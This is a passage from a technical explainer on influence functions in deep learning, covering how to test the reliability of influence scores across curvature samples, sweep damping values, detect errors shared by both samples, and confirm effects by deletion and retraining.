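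The floor can also be too high when a real outlier varies a lot between batches. In the ResNet-50 that Vigna and Bontemps studied, the top eigenvalue ranged from 556 to 829 across runs on 128 images. If two batches had those curvatures along the same direction, the largest eigenvalue of their difference would be at least 273/√2 = 193. Four of the network's eight clear outliers were smaller than 193. One remedy is to remove from both Hessians the directions that have already passed the held-out test, then measure the floor for the rest.

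### How reliable are influence scores?

Researchers can test influence scores by calculating them twice with the same weights, query and candidate training examples, but with curvature matrices estimated from separate samples. Neither sample should contain the candidates, because using an example to estimate the curvature lowers its score.

Suppose each score is a stable part with variance V plus an independent error with variance N. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then

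r = V/(V + N),

which is the reliability of one set. Averaging m sets divides the error variance by m, so the reliability of the average is

V/(V + N/m) = mr/(1 + (m − 1)r).

The Spearman–Brown formula, from the theory of psychological tests, gives the reliability of an average of several sets of scores. If two sets have a correlation of 0.6, their average has a reliability of 0.75, and six such sets are enough to reach 0.9. The correlation between the scores and their stable part is the square root of the reliability, or 0.77 for a single set.

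The formula assumes the errors average to zero, which isn't true of a noisy inverse. In the earlier example, where batches gave inverses of 67 or 200, the average of many scores would converge on 133. Averaging the curvature matrices before inverting them would converge on the correct value, 100. Separate samples are useful for measuring reliability, but the final scores should come from the combined data.

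A correlation over all training examples can also be high even when the top of the ranking changes. If a few thousand of a million examples have very large gradients, their scores may be extreme in both samples and produce a high correlation, even if the ten most influential examples differ. Researchers who want to name individual examples should report, for each query, how many of the top ten appear in both rankings.

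The study of vision-language models described earlier used this kind of test. It would be more informative for a language model with low damping, where the inverse amplifies flat directions much more.

### Repeating the calculation with different damping

High damping makes scores from different samples agree, but it also changes what they measure. Researchers can separate these effects by calculating the scores at a range of damping values, with at least two curvature samples at each. For the earlier three-example ranking, the table shows the scores across damping values using the exact curvature matrix, which has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01.

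| Damping δ | Example A | Example B | Example C | Top-ranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 19.9 | 16.9 | 21.8 | C |
| 0.001 | 19.1 | 15.6 | 20.2 | C |
| 0.01 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 12.0 | A |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | A |
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | A |

C ranks first only when δ is below 0.0025. The sampling error in the flat eigenvalue was 0.005, so C's lead depends on a direction that one batch measures poorly. More examples could settle whether the lead is real. A and C are the top two at every value of δ, so a report could safely name both without ranking them.

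A large gradient can keep an example near the top for every δ even if the example isn't influential, because its score stays high when damping removes almost all the curvature information. An example that appears only at low damping may reflect a real effect, since Wang and colleagues found that flat directions helped to predict retraining. Agreement between samples at that low damping would be evidence that its score is stable.

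*Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* illustrates why the sweep should include more than one sample. In its uncorrected single-batch calculations, the best constant was much larger than it was on the full training set. A researcher who tuned the constant on one batch would therefore have chosen it partly to suppress that batch's noise.

### Errors that both samples share

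Agreement between samples can't reveal an error that affects both in the same way. In the earlier one-weight example, K-FAC would give a curvature of 4 instead of 8 on any two large samples, so the two estimates would agree and both be wrong. Measuring the curvature on text unlike the training data, or at weights far from a minimum, would cause the same problem.

Reliability limits how well influence scores can predict retraining. If the curvature errors are independent of the retraining results, scores with a reliability of 0.6 can't have a correlation above 0.77 with those results, even after a correction for retraining noise. But if the reliability is 0.99 and the corrected correlation is only 0.2, sampling noise in the curvature can't explain the low correlation. The cause must be something the samples share, such as the approximation, the damping or the difference between an influence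 function and retraining.

Only removing examples and retraining can show whether they caused a behaviour. A useful experiment would compare the effects of deleting three groups of equal size: examples that ranked highly in both samples, examples that ranked highly in only one, and random examples with similar gradient lengths. Deleting examples in groups also takes fewer runs. In the earlier example, measuring the effect of one deletion took 800 runs of each kind. If the effects add up, deleting 50 such examples changes the loss by 0.5, which is five standard errors with two runs of each kind.
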